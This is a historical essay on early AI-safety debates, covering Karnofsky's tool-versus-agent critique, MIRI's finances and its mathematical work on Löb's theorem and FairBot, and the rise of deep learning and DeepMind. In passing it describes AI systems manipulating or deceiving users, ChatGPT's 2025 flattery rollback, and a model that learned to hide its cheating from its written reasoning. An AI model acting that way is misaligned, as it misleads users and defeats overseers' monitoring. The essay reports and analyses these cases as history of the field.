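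He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would depend on the laws of physics, which physicists revise, and on an exact definition of "safe", which nobody had. He proposed building simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying how they behaved. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would protect humanity from dangerous technology. Meanwhile he worried more about malicious people misusing early AGI.

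LessWrong's readers argued over the essay in a thread of the same name (2010). Goertzel's opponents argued that untested code nearly always has bugs, and that testing a self-improving AGI might itself set off the takeoff. Some also held that the range of acceptable outcomes is so small that without a proof the chance of hitting it is close to zero. One reader suggested that a clever machine would choose to cooperate with people, just as a productive country gains by trading with a less productive one. Others replied that a country can't take its trading partner apart and build a better one from the pieces. When someone asked for a link to a single well-organised statement of the Institute's argument, the best anyone could offer was a 44-page paper by Yudkowsky, which the person did not think answered the request.

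Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's new executive director, took up the dispute in January 2012 in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012). The two men agreed that AGI would probably arrive this century and that making it go well would take careful effort, but they disagreed about goals. Goertzel felt that turning every molecule in the universe into a picture of Mickey Mouse would be a stupid goal, even for a machine that was good at achieving it. Muehlhauser answered that it was stupid only by human standards, which such a machine would not share. This was Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which was consistent with Goertzel's own working definition of intelligence, "achieving complex goals in complex environments".

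OpenCog did not lead to AGI, but Goertzel was largely right about how people would learn to make AI safer. Developers built systems, studied how they behaved and adjusted the next ones. Their models learned about human values from human writing and feedback rather than from a formal definition. Nobody has proved any of these models safe. The Scary Idea is about what happens after a takeoff, so this record does not refute it.

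### Karnofsky's three objections

GiveWell looks for charities with evidence that they do a lot of good, and people kept asking it to evaluate the Institute. Holden Karnofsky, its co-executive director, spent six weeks in 2011 discussing the matter with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and a donor to the Institute. They published the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn put the chance of humanity dying in an AGI disaster at 10% or more. Karnofsky thought that working on safety so early was like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, was also on the first call and suspected that "friendly" and "unfriendly" were so vague that they might not apply at all to whatever people eventually built.

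In May 2012 Karnofsky posted a long critique on LessWrong, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. He made three main objections to its argument.

Karnofsky argued first that a superintelligence designed to be Friendly would still be extremely dangerous. The Institute expected an AGI to maximize a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the Institute wrote a utility function it believed to be Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the reasoning. He put the chance of disaster at over 90% if the Institute then switched the AGI on. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or that rest on a wrong definition of "secure". Karnofsky added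 that the AGI's model of the world might contain an error that showed up only after the AGI had changed its surroundings. In his experience, complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

The second objection was that the Institute had ignored a safer kind of machine. Google Maps is better than people at planning routes. It compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. It has no reason to trick anyone. Karnofsky called such a system a tool, and he contrasted it with an agent, which acts on its own conclusions. Each follows two steps:

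| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Using the data available, find the action that would score highest on some measure | Show the user that action, its likely effects and the main alternatives |
| Agent | The same | Carry out the action |

If programmers can separate the steps, they can choose which version of step 2 to write. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that AGI could too. People could then use a tool AGI to study how to build a safe agent, which would make the Institute's early theories unnecessary.

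His third objection was that the Institute's scenario required too many things to be true at once. If a story has five independent steps and each is 70% likely, the whole story is 17% likely. The Institute's work would matter only if AGI arrived in a sudden jump, before specialised AI had transformed the world or made the problem much easier to study. The scenario also required intelligence and friendliness to be separate achievements. Karnofsky noted that the makers of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, could judge its intelligence only by how helpful it was. He gave odds of over 90% that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to look meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

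Tallinn had already used this kind of reasoning against him. For tool AGI to make the Institute's work pointless, it would have to be the first kind of AGI anyone built, work without harmful side effects, and never be used to make another kind. Tallinn thought the chance of all three was probably below 1%.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the second objection that summer. In his emails to Tallinn, Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through every possible action, predicts and scores the result of each, and reports the best. Yudkowsky pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route, because there are too many. A planner for the whole world would have to use shortcuts, and its answers would depend on those shortcuts as well as on what the user wanted. To beat humans at hard problems, it might also have to invent new methods and write its own programs.

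He then turned to the instruction to explain the plan. Suppose the AI recommends a DNA sequence that it predicts will make a protein that cures cancer. If the user asks why, the honest answer may be a calculation that no human can follow. The designers will therefore want the AI to choose explanations that people can understand, which requires a way to score explanations by their effect on the listener.

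Each obvious way of scoring explanations can go wrong. If the AI scores an explanation by how accurate the user's beliefs are afterwards, it can score well by making its predictions come true. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from the LessWrong commenter Viliam Bur, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that there is no cure and that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself in despair, so the prediction is correct, the disease is gone and the treatment cost nothing. If the AI instead scores explanations by how well things turn out, it has a reason to tell the user falsehoods that lead to a good result. If it scores them by how happy the user is, it may persuade him to take drugs.

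Yudkowsky concluded that a tool would need much the same specialists as an agent, people who can tell from an AI's mathematics what it would do in the world. He compared them to a machine learning professional who can optimise sales for an orange company or a banana company. He accepted that a tool might be somewhat safer, but he didn't think the solution was so obvious that the Institute had been negligent in not discussing it, since prominent AI researchers had proposed many others and had not converged on this one. He also disputed Karnofsky's account of software, pointing out that cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs buy shares without asking anyone, because waiting for a human isn't worth the delay.

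Bur's example does not quite refute Karnofsky, because Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to maximise anything in step 2. It would use a fixed method of display, as a map does. Neither man showed whether such a method could explain a plan much cleverer than any its reader could devise.

Muehlhauser added the simpler argument that even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had anticipated this. He thought that anyone so reckless would not bother with a theory of Friendliness either, and that the remedy would be security measures to stop such people.

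### What people built

The first widely used systems with broad abilities were tools. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions in text and left the user to decide what to do. It had no written utility function and grew out of ordinary software development, much as Karnofsky had expected.

In 2011 Tallinn asked whether it would be trivial to turn a tool into an agent by adding a "main loop" that keeps asking it what to do next and does it. Karnofsky answered "Probably though not definitely", but he expected people to do this only once they were very confident that it was safe. In March 2023 a program called Auto-GPT added such a loop to OpenAI's models. It prompted the model for a next step, carried it out, fed back the result and repeated the process. The large companies then trained models specifically for this kind of work.

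Karnofsky was right that useful tools could come first, but he overestimated how cautious people would be with them. Yudkowsky's point that waiting for a human takes time explains much of what happened. An assistant that writes a program, runs it and fixes the errors saves far more time than one that only suggests changes.

His warning about explanations also had some substance. Developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, which rewards answers that people like. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Karnofsky had hoped that a tool would let people see its reasoning clearly. Models now write out their reasoning, but in the Google training run described earlier, a misplaced penalty taught a model to stop mentioning its cheating.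 These failures are much milder than Bur's example, and people found them by testing, as Karnofsky and Goertzel had recommended.

Yudkowsky's claim about skills has held up less well. Most people who make language models safer are machine learning researchers who run experiments, and few of them derive an AI's behaviour from its mathematics. Karnofsky's third objection was partly right too. The Institute's decision theories play no part in training today's leading models, and much of what makes a model useful also makes it follow instructions. But the distinction between capable systems and systems with good goals is still meaningful, and a large research field studies it.

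### A charity in disorder

The other half of Karnofsky's critique was about the Institute as an organisation. It claimed to be working on the most important problem in the world, yet it had published little for its size, and its staff spent much of their time on blog posts and rationality training. It also had few impressive endorsements. Supporters mentioned Ray Kurzweil and PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel, but Karnofsky had found no statement from either endorsing the Institute's specific views, and he suspected that both disagreed with them.

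He was also unimpressed by the common belief among its supporters that they were unusually rational. He had enjoyed Yudkowsky's Sequences and agreed with most of them, but he argued that someone can write good essays on what makes a basketball player great without being able to play. He wanted to see achievements that outsiders would recognise, such as a successful business or a major prize.

Two former employees stole $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year. Timelines records that an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered the embezzlement that November. The Institute made her its chief compliance officer in December and its chief operating officer in April 2010. By 2012 it had won judgments ordering the former employees to repay the full amount, but it had recovered only several thousand dollars.

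Muehlhauser conceded much of this. He had joined as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, with no management experience. After reading a draft of the critique, he said Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. He admitted the Institute had not tried very hard to get endorsements. He defended its thin research record by saying that it first had to attract enough money and talented people to form a research team.

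His method was to read what experts said about a problem, ask people who had solved it before, and do what they advised. When he phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Under the new management, the Institute produced a strategic plan, a donor database and monthly progress reports. It also merged its bank accounts, and at least three staff members now checked them regularly. He suggested that these improvements had depended on better funding, but one reader replied that many of them cost very little and were in a beginners' guide to running a nonprofit. Yudkowsky said he had known that he lacked the ability to run the organisation, and that donors had kept it going until it found someone who could.

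The Institute also narrowed its work. In 2012 it spun off its rationality training as the Center for Applied Rationality. That December, Singularity University, a separate organisation, announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit. In January 2013 the Institute changed its name and turned to mathematical research.

### Who paid

A few rich donors kept the Institute running. Thiel offered to match up to $100,000 of other people's donations in the winter of 2005–06, and he or his foundation remained an important funder until 2015. *SIAI* (2011), an outsider's review of the charity's tax filings, found that three donors had given $323,000 in 2007: $125,000 from Thiel, $123,000 from Robert Zahra and $75,000 from Brian Cartmell. The reviewer had expected mostly small donors. The number of small donors was growing by 2010, and in the winter of 2010–11 Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans,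 encouraged them by matching gifts up to $125,000.

In early 2011 the staff told GiveWell that the Institute spent around $500,000 a year. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, Vassar $60,000, Willey Labenz $50,000 and Anna Salamon $36,000. The Summit made a small profit. According to *SIAI*, the Institute had taken in more than it spent in every year from 2002 to 2009 except 2008, but its reserves would not last a year without donations. It was therefore a serious threat when Karnofsky suggested that donors who cared about existential risk put their money aside for better organisations in future.

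### Effective altruism and the far future

Karnofsky belonged to a new movement, effective altruism, which uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. He and Elie Hassenfeld had founded GiveWell in 2007. In November 2009 Toby Ord and William MacAskill, two Oxford philosophers, launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledged at least a tenth of their income to fight poverty. MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours in 2011 to advise people on careers that do good. Later that year Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours set up a parent body, the Centre for Effective Altruism, which gave the movement its name.

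These groups mostly began with global poverty, where they could measure results, but nobody could measure a reduction in the risk from AI. Some of the Institute's supporters told Karnofsky that this did not matter, because the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation.

He considered this a form of "Pascal's mugging", Yudkowsky's name for a puzzle in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty, but if the number of people is large enough, multiplying it by the tiny probability that he can carry it out still seems to favour paying.

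In 2011 Karnofsky had argued on GiveWell's blog that people should not take such calculations literally. A simple version of his argument starts with a belief that the good done by charities follows a bell curve, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates that one charity does *X* units of good, but the estimate is so rough that its likely error is also *X*. Combining the two by the standard rules of probability gives a best guess of

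*X* / (1 + *X*²).

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01, so larger initial estimates end up with smaller adjusted values. This result depends heavily on the bell curve, which makes a hugely effective charity almost impossible from the start. If a few charities do thousands of times more good than the rest, large estimates should be reduced much less.

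The computer scientist Nick Szabo attacked singularity believers on similar grounds in an essay that LessWrong readers discussed in *Beware Pascal's Scams*. He argued that a low probability in such cases usually reflects poor evidence, unlike the known odds of a lottery.

Vassar, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, all leading figures at the Institute, rejected the tiny-chance argument too. Muehlhauser wrote that the Institute was arguing that the probability was not tiny. They disagreed with Karnofsky about how likely an AI disaster was and whether the Institute could do anything about it.

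Nick Beckstead made the fullest case for giving priority to the distant future in his doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years.
2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically large.
3. In that case, what matters most is improving humanity's long-term prospects.
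4. Some things that people can do now would improve those prospects by an amount that is not ridiculously small.
5. So the best actions are mainly those with the best effects on the far future.

Bostrom had calculated that if a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average.

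The fourth premise is meant to keep the argument from becoming another Pascal's mugging, and it is the hardest to establish. A donor in 2013 could not check whether a gift to MIRI had reduced the risk by a millionth of a point, left it unchanged, or increased it, as Karnofsky feared it might. Some philosophers also reject the third premise because they believe we have no duty to bring happy people into existence. On their view, extinction is terrible mainly for the people who are alive when it happens. Beckstead argued that such views have implausible consequences in other cases. His conclusion applied to any lasting improvement in the course of civilisation, not only to work on AI.

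Beckstead belonged to the movement and had helped start a Giving What We Can chapter at Rutgers. His argument appealed to people who already believed that distance should not affect how much a life matters, because he extended that belief to time. In the summer of 2013 staff from GiveWell, 80,000 Hours and MIRI met at an Effective Altruism Summit in the San Francisco Bay Area.

Even in his critique, Karnofsky called the reduction of existential risk "a relatively high-potential cause", and he put it on the agenda of GiveWell Labs, a project for exploring causes beyond GiveWell's usual ones. That project became Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he now considered AI risk far more important than he once had. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 that year, nearly as much as the Institute's budget for 2009.

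## 2012–early 2014: Mathematics at MIRI and the arrival of deep learning

At the start of 2012 the Singularity Institute did research, taught rationality and ran an annual conference, but a year later it did only research.

The rationality training went to a new charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). Its president, Julia Galef, presented the idea at that year's Singularity Summit. Psychologists had spent four decades listing errors in human judgement, and CFAR hoped to train people out of some of them in multi-day workshops. Yudkowsky also wanted CFAR to take over as much of the community-building as possible.

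The Institute had held the Summit since 2006. According to MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a page of recordings, the event regularly drew over 800 people, and its speakers included Ray Kurzweil, Peter Norvig and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Singularity University (2012), a Silicon Valley school that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced on 6 December that it had bought the conference. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), the Singularity Institute told supporters that most of the money would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". Muehlhauser summed up twelve years of movement-building in the same issue as "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research."

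The sale also required a new name, because people confused the Institute with the University. In January 2013 the Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It chose a bland name because researchers had said they might feel awkward working somewhere whose name sounded narrow or "partisan".

*MIRI's Strategy for 2013*, published that April, put mathematics first (MIRI, 2013). MIRI left most public outreach to Oxford and Cambridge, whose prestige it could not match. It also cut back on forecasting and strategy, because few people could do this work well and much of the existing analysis had never been written down. A mathematician, by contrast, can quickly understand a precisely stated problem and may enjoy working on it without caring about AI risk. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on a draft of MIRI's first result within hours of its being posted.

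MIRI found its mathematicians through workshops, most of them a week long. It held five in 2013, with 35 researchers in all. Fifteen had doctorates, nine in mathematics and four in computer science. At the end of the year, MIRI's *2013 in Review* listed five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

### Can an AI trust its successor?

The experiment that led to this strategy took place in Berkeley in November 2012. Yudkowsky spent a week with Paul Christiano, of the University of California, Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, who both worked at Google. They studied how an AI that designs its own successors, as Good had imagined, can be sure that the next one will keep the same goal.

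Testing would not be enough, in Yudkowsky's view. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of ruining the goal, the goal has only a 37% chance of surviving a hundred rewrites. A proof carries no such risk at each step, provided that its axioms are true. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky introduced a paper with Herreshoff about AIs that approve successors much like themselves, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The difficulty appears in the simplest case:

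1. An AI, A, uses a proof system T, which is a set of axioms and rules of inference. It acts only when T proves that the act will serve its goal.
2. A considers building B, a more intelligent AI that has the same goal and also acts only on proofs in T.
3. A cannot check B's future actions one by one. If it could predict them all, B would not be more intelligent.
4. So A needs a general argument. B will act only when T proves that the act serves the goal, and if everything T proves is true, everything B does will serve the goal.
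5. To use this argument, A must prove, in T, that whatever T proves is true.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules out the last step. If □φ means "T proves φ", then trusting T about φ means accepting □φ → φ, which says that if T proves φ, φ is true. Löb showed that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ. So if T could prove that it is trustworthy about the statement "0 = 1", it would also prove that 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. A consistent system can therefore prove its own trustworthiness only about statements it already proves, which does not help with the proofs that B has yet to find.

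The proof of Löb's theorem is short. Logicians can construct a sentence S equivalent to "if T proves S, then φ". Suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

- If T proves S, it also proves that it does so, because a proof is something it can check. From S and □S it then derives φ. So □S implies □φ.
- By assumption □φ implies φ, so □S implies φ. But this is what S amounts to, so T has now proved S.
- T therefore proves □S as well, and φ follows.

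A could avoid the obstacle by using a stronger system, T plus an axiom that everything T proves is true. It could then approve a successor that uses T alone. But that successor could approve only one with a still weaker system. Each generation would therefore trust less mathematics than the one before, which an AI has no good reason to accept.

### Probabilities in place of proofs

Christiano came to the workshop with an idea for weakening the demand. It dealt with a closely related limit, which Alfred Tarski had established in the 1930s. A language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false". Christiano proposed a system that gives every sentence a probability, including sentences about its own probabilities. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky's post of March 2013, states the main principle. For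 every sentence φ and all fractions *a* and *b*,

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

Here P(φ) is the probability the system assigns to φ, and P('φ') is the system's own expression for that probability. Whenever P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions, the system assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does.

Yudkowsky applied this principle to the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If the system assigns it 29%, the principle makes the system certain that the number is below 30%. It is then certain that the sentence is true and should have assigned it 100%. If the system assigns 31%, it is certain that the sentence is false and should have assigned it 0%. The only consistent answer is exactly 30%. The system is then certain that the number is between 29.99% and 30.01%, but it can't determine whether the number is below 30%, so no contradiction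 follows. The system can be certain of its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not of their exact values.

The four men spent the week proving that successive versions of the idea could not work. A day after the workshop was due to end, they found one that seemed to work. MIRI made the result public in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013). The mathematician John Baez wrote about it, and a LessWrong reader noticed that the main theorem, as printed, was trivially true. The proof established the stronger statement Christiano had meant, so he only had to correct the wording.

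The result did not fully solve the problem of trusting a successor. A fixed-point theorem guaranteed that suitable probabilities exist but gave no way to compute them, and nobody had shown how a self-modifying AI would use them. Yudkowsky mentioned both gaps when he announced the result. The principle also describes the system from outside, whereas an AI reasoning about a successor like itself would benefit from using the principle in its own reasoning. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, showed that no such system can assign positive probability to the combination of its own coherence and an internal version of the principle.

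### Programs that prove they will cooperate

Löb's theorem was an obstacle to self-trust, but it proved useful in the prisoner's dilemma. Timeless reasoners could cooperate in a single round if they knew that they ran the same computation. In the 1980s, game theorists had found a similar result for programs that can read each other's source code. A program with the rule "cooperate only if the opponent's code is identical to mine" cooperates with its copies and can't be exploited, but it defects against a program that differs from it by only one comment. Two programs also can't simply simulate each other, because each simulation would contain another, without end.

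*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that look for proofs instead. One of them, FairBot, searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms are true, no opponent can exploit it. It is less obvious how FairBot plays against another FairBot, since each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, and mutual defection looks just as consistent as mutual cooperation.

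Vladimir Slepnev, a LessWrong member, had found the answer. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates".

1. By the way the programs work, □B → A and □A → B.
2. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each half, so □(A and B) implies both □A and □B.
3. Putting these together, □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable.

Each program therefore finds its proof, and both cooperate. They can be written in different programming languages and, to some extent, use different axioms.

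FairBot's one flaw, at least from a selfish point of view, is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could earn more by defecting. Barasz and his co-authors fixed this with PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in a slightly stronger system, which adds the axiom that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Without that axiom, it could not prove that another PrudentBot would pass the test, so the two would not cooperate. Barasz and his co-authors did not find a best program, and they described several obstacles to defining one.

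This work has lasted better than the attempt at self-trust. The original programs could search through proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Andrew Critch extended the result to programs with limited resources in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) still uses the FairBot proof. But the approach depends on opponents whose code can be read and reasoned about. Anyone with the file can read a large neural network's weights, but nobody knows how to prove from them that the network will cooperate.

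### Was it about real AI?

Some of MIRI's critics were relieved to see any technical work. One LessWrong reader admitted that a year earlier MIRI had seemed to be spending its funds on Harry Potter fan fiction. Another argued that the new work was probably irrelevant, because there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible designs for a future AI and research on any one of them was very unlikely to matter. He thought MIRI could do more good by spreading rationality and helping capable, well-meaning people into positions of influence, and that safety research could wait until people knew roughly what AGI would look like.

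Yudkowsky conceded that the content of the tiling paper was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work", but defended it with a comparison to chess. A program with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end and working backwards. Nobody can run that program, but a person who cannot describe it does not understand the problem well enough to write a good chess program for a real computer. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, added that this kind of understanding is easy to underrate once people have it. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe had argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the position, and in 1950 Claude Shannon described the ideal method.

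In chess, theory came first and programmers spent decades approximating it. Comparing AGI to chess assumes that AGI would develop the same way. Deep learning developed differently, with engineers building systems that worked long before anyone could explain why they worked so well.

In October 2013, MIRI's staff faced the same objection in person when Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met Holden Karnofsky, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, and Dario Amodei, then a biophysicist. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* is the transcript. Karnofsky asked whether the work was likely to directly affect how AI turned out. Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to some random AGI project in 30 years with results that would make its system safe. He expected success only from a project that had cared about safety from the start. Steinhardt was less convinced that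 safety had to be part of a design from the beginning. He also disputed that AI researchers generally saw an AI's reasoning about itself as an important problem, and doubted that mathematicians were the best people to recruit.

They also disagreed about how much testing could show. Yudkowsky accepted statistical guarantees when future conditions resemble the trials, but he thought a superintelligence would face conditions that nobody had been able to test, and that a mistake it made in rewriting itself could be permanent. He did not believe that testing could give even a 90% chance of success. Steinhardt thought that a system brittle enough to work 10,000 times and then do something terrible would probably not function well enough to be dangerous.

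When MIRI first assessed its programme, Muehlhauser judged that the institute had published about as much progress on Friendly AI in 2013 as in all previous years combined. But the workshops had led to less independent research than he had hoped, and leading researchers kept telling him that the work was not formal or clear enough.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research, because it now thought technical work very unlikely to succeed in time. The researchers who had continued the mathematical programme left that year. One of them, Abram Demski, kept working on self-trust. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches basic results for such agents, including some that use versions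 of updateless decision theory. If they are right, the obstacle MIRI spent much of 2013 on came largely from modelling an AI as a theorem prover.

### Deep learning arrives

A month before the Berkeley workshop, the organisers of an image-recognition contest had announced the results. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with five guesses for each photograph. The winner's five guesses missed the correct label 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

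The winners were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. They used a deep neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by adjustable weights. A training program adjusted the network's roughly 60 million weights a little at a time to reduce its errors on 1.2 million pictures. Nobody wrote rules for telling a leopard from a cheetah. The idea was decades old, but the large set of pictures was recent, and so were the two gaming graphics cards that did the training in under a week.

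In December 2013 a London company, DeepMind, used a similar network to play Atari video games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues gave it only the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible moves. For each move, the network estimated the total reward that would follow. After every step, training pushed that estimate towards

reward just received + γ × (highest estimate for the next screen),

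where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. One design, with the same settings throughout, learned seven games. It beat earlier methods on six of them and an expert human player on three.

This was closer to the agents in the Institute's arguments than most AI of the time was, because it chose actions to get reward and learned to do so without anyone writing down a strategy.

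### How much did they notice?

LessWrong's members had access to a good forecast from Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, who answered questions for the forum in 2011. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity soon after reaching human level, he said the chance might be 5% or 50%, and that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

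The Institute was also in touch with neural network researchers. On 14 December 2012 four of its members visited IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory that had won several contests with deep networks, to talk about the safety of future AI. The Institute's newsletter the following week included items on a walking robot and the new centre at Cambridge but did not mention the ImageNet result. Yudkowsky had been dismissive of neural networks in the Sequences, and MIRI's workshops in 2013 dealt with logic and decision theory.

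By October 2013, MIRI's leaders took machine learning seriously as a route to AGI. Muehlhauser told Karnofsky's group that the easiest and fastest route was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". Amodei asked them to imagine that Google, in 10 or 20 years, had built a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex. Yudkowsky asked whether it would work the way the brain does. He said that much of the cortex might be running one general method, and that a machine that had found the same method for vision could probably apply it to many other things. This was a good guess about deep learning, whose methods soon spread from pictures to speech, translation and text. Yudkowsky was willing to use such a system as one part of a Friendly AI, but thought nobody could take a whole AI built without regard to safety and make it Friendly afterwards.

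MIRI gave some thought to machine learning, but it expected the fastest route to AI to be different from the safe one, and it worked on the safe one. The weakness of this plan was that people on the faster route had no reason to wait. Even a blogger who researched logic and had long argued that AI should use more expressive formal languages admitted in *Where is AI Headed?* (2013) that the field was in some ways moving in the opposite direction.

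### DeepMind and its backers

DeepMind owed a good deal to this small community. Legg finished his doctoral thesis under Marcus Hutter at IDSIA in 2008. It covered the mathematics of superintelligent machines, ended with a discussion of their dangers, and won him a $10,000 prize from the Institute's Canadian branch. In 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former chess prodigy, and Mustafa Suleyman.

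Legg and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit that August. They also wanted to meet Peter Thiel, who helped pay for the event, and they met him at a party at his house, where Hassabis talked to him about chess. Thiel's venture fund became one of the company's first large investors. Jaan Tallinn, another of the Institute's donors, also invested in the company and advised it, partly to stay close to people who might build AGI.

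Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. As a condition of the sale, DeepMind's founders required Google to set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. Google never published the names of the board's members, so outsiders could not judge whether it did anything. The Institute's conference and donors had helped to launch DeepMind, one of the leading developers of AGI, while MIRI still had one full-time researcher.

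The contacts made in these years contributed to safety research of a kind that MIRI had not planned. In 2017 Christiano, Legg and Amodei, with others, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which trained networks on Atari games and simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

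### Concern spreads

In 2011 Tallinn shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to move to Cambridge. Tallinn said he thought he was more likely to die in an AI accident than of cancer or heart disease. Price introduced him to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, and in 2012 the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, with early money from Tallinn. The centre studied biotechnology and climate change as well as AI. When newspapers reported on it that November, many used pictures of killer robots from the *Terminator* films, but they also quoted two eminent professors who took the danger seriously, and few journalists had covered the Institute so seriously.

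A separate group of people was concerned with actual robot weapons. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of charities, launched publicly in London the following April. Its members asked whether a machine could tell a soldier from a civilian, and who would be responsible if it killed the wrong person. Neither question depends on superintelligence, and the campaign had little to do with LessWrong or MIRI.

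The issue of autonomous weapons reached governments much sooner. In November 2013, the countries in the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to hold talks on it. The talks began in 2014, and in November 2026 governments agreed to start drafting international rules. The United States and Russia have resisted a legally binding agreement.
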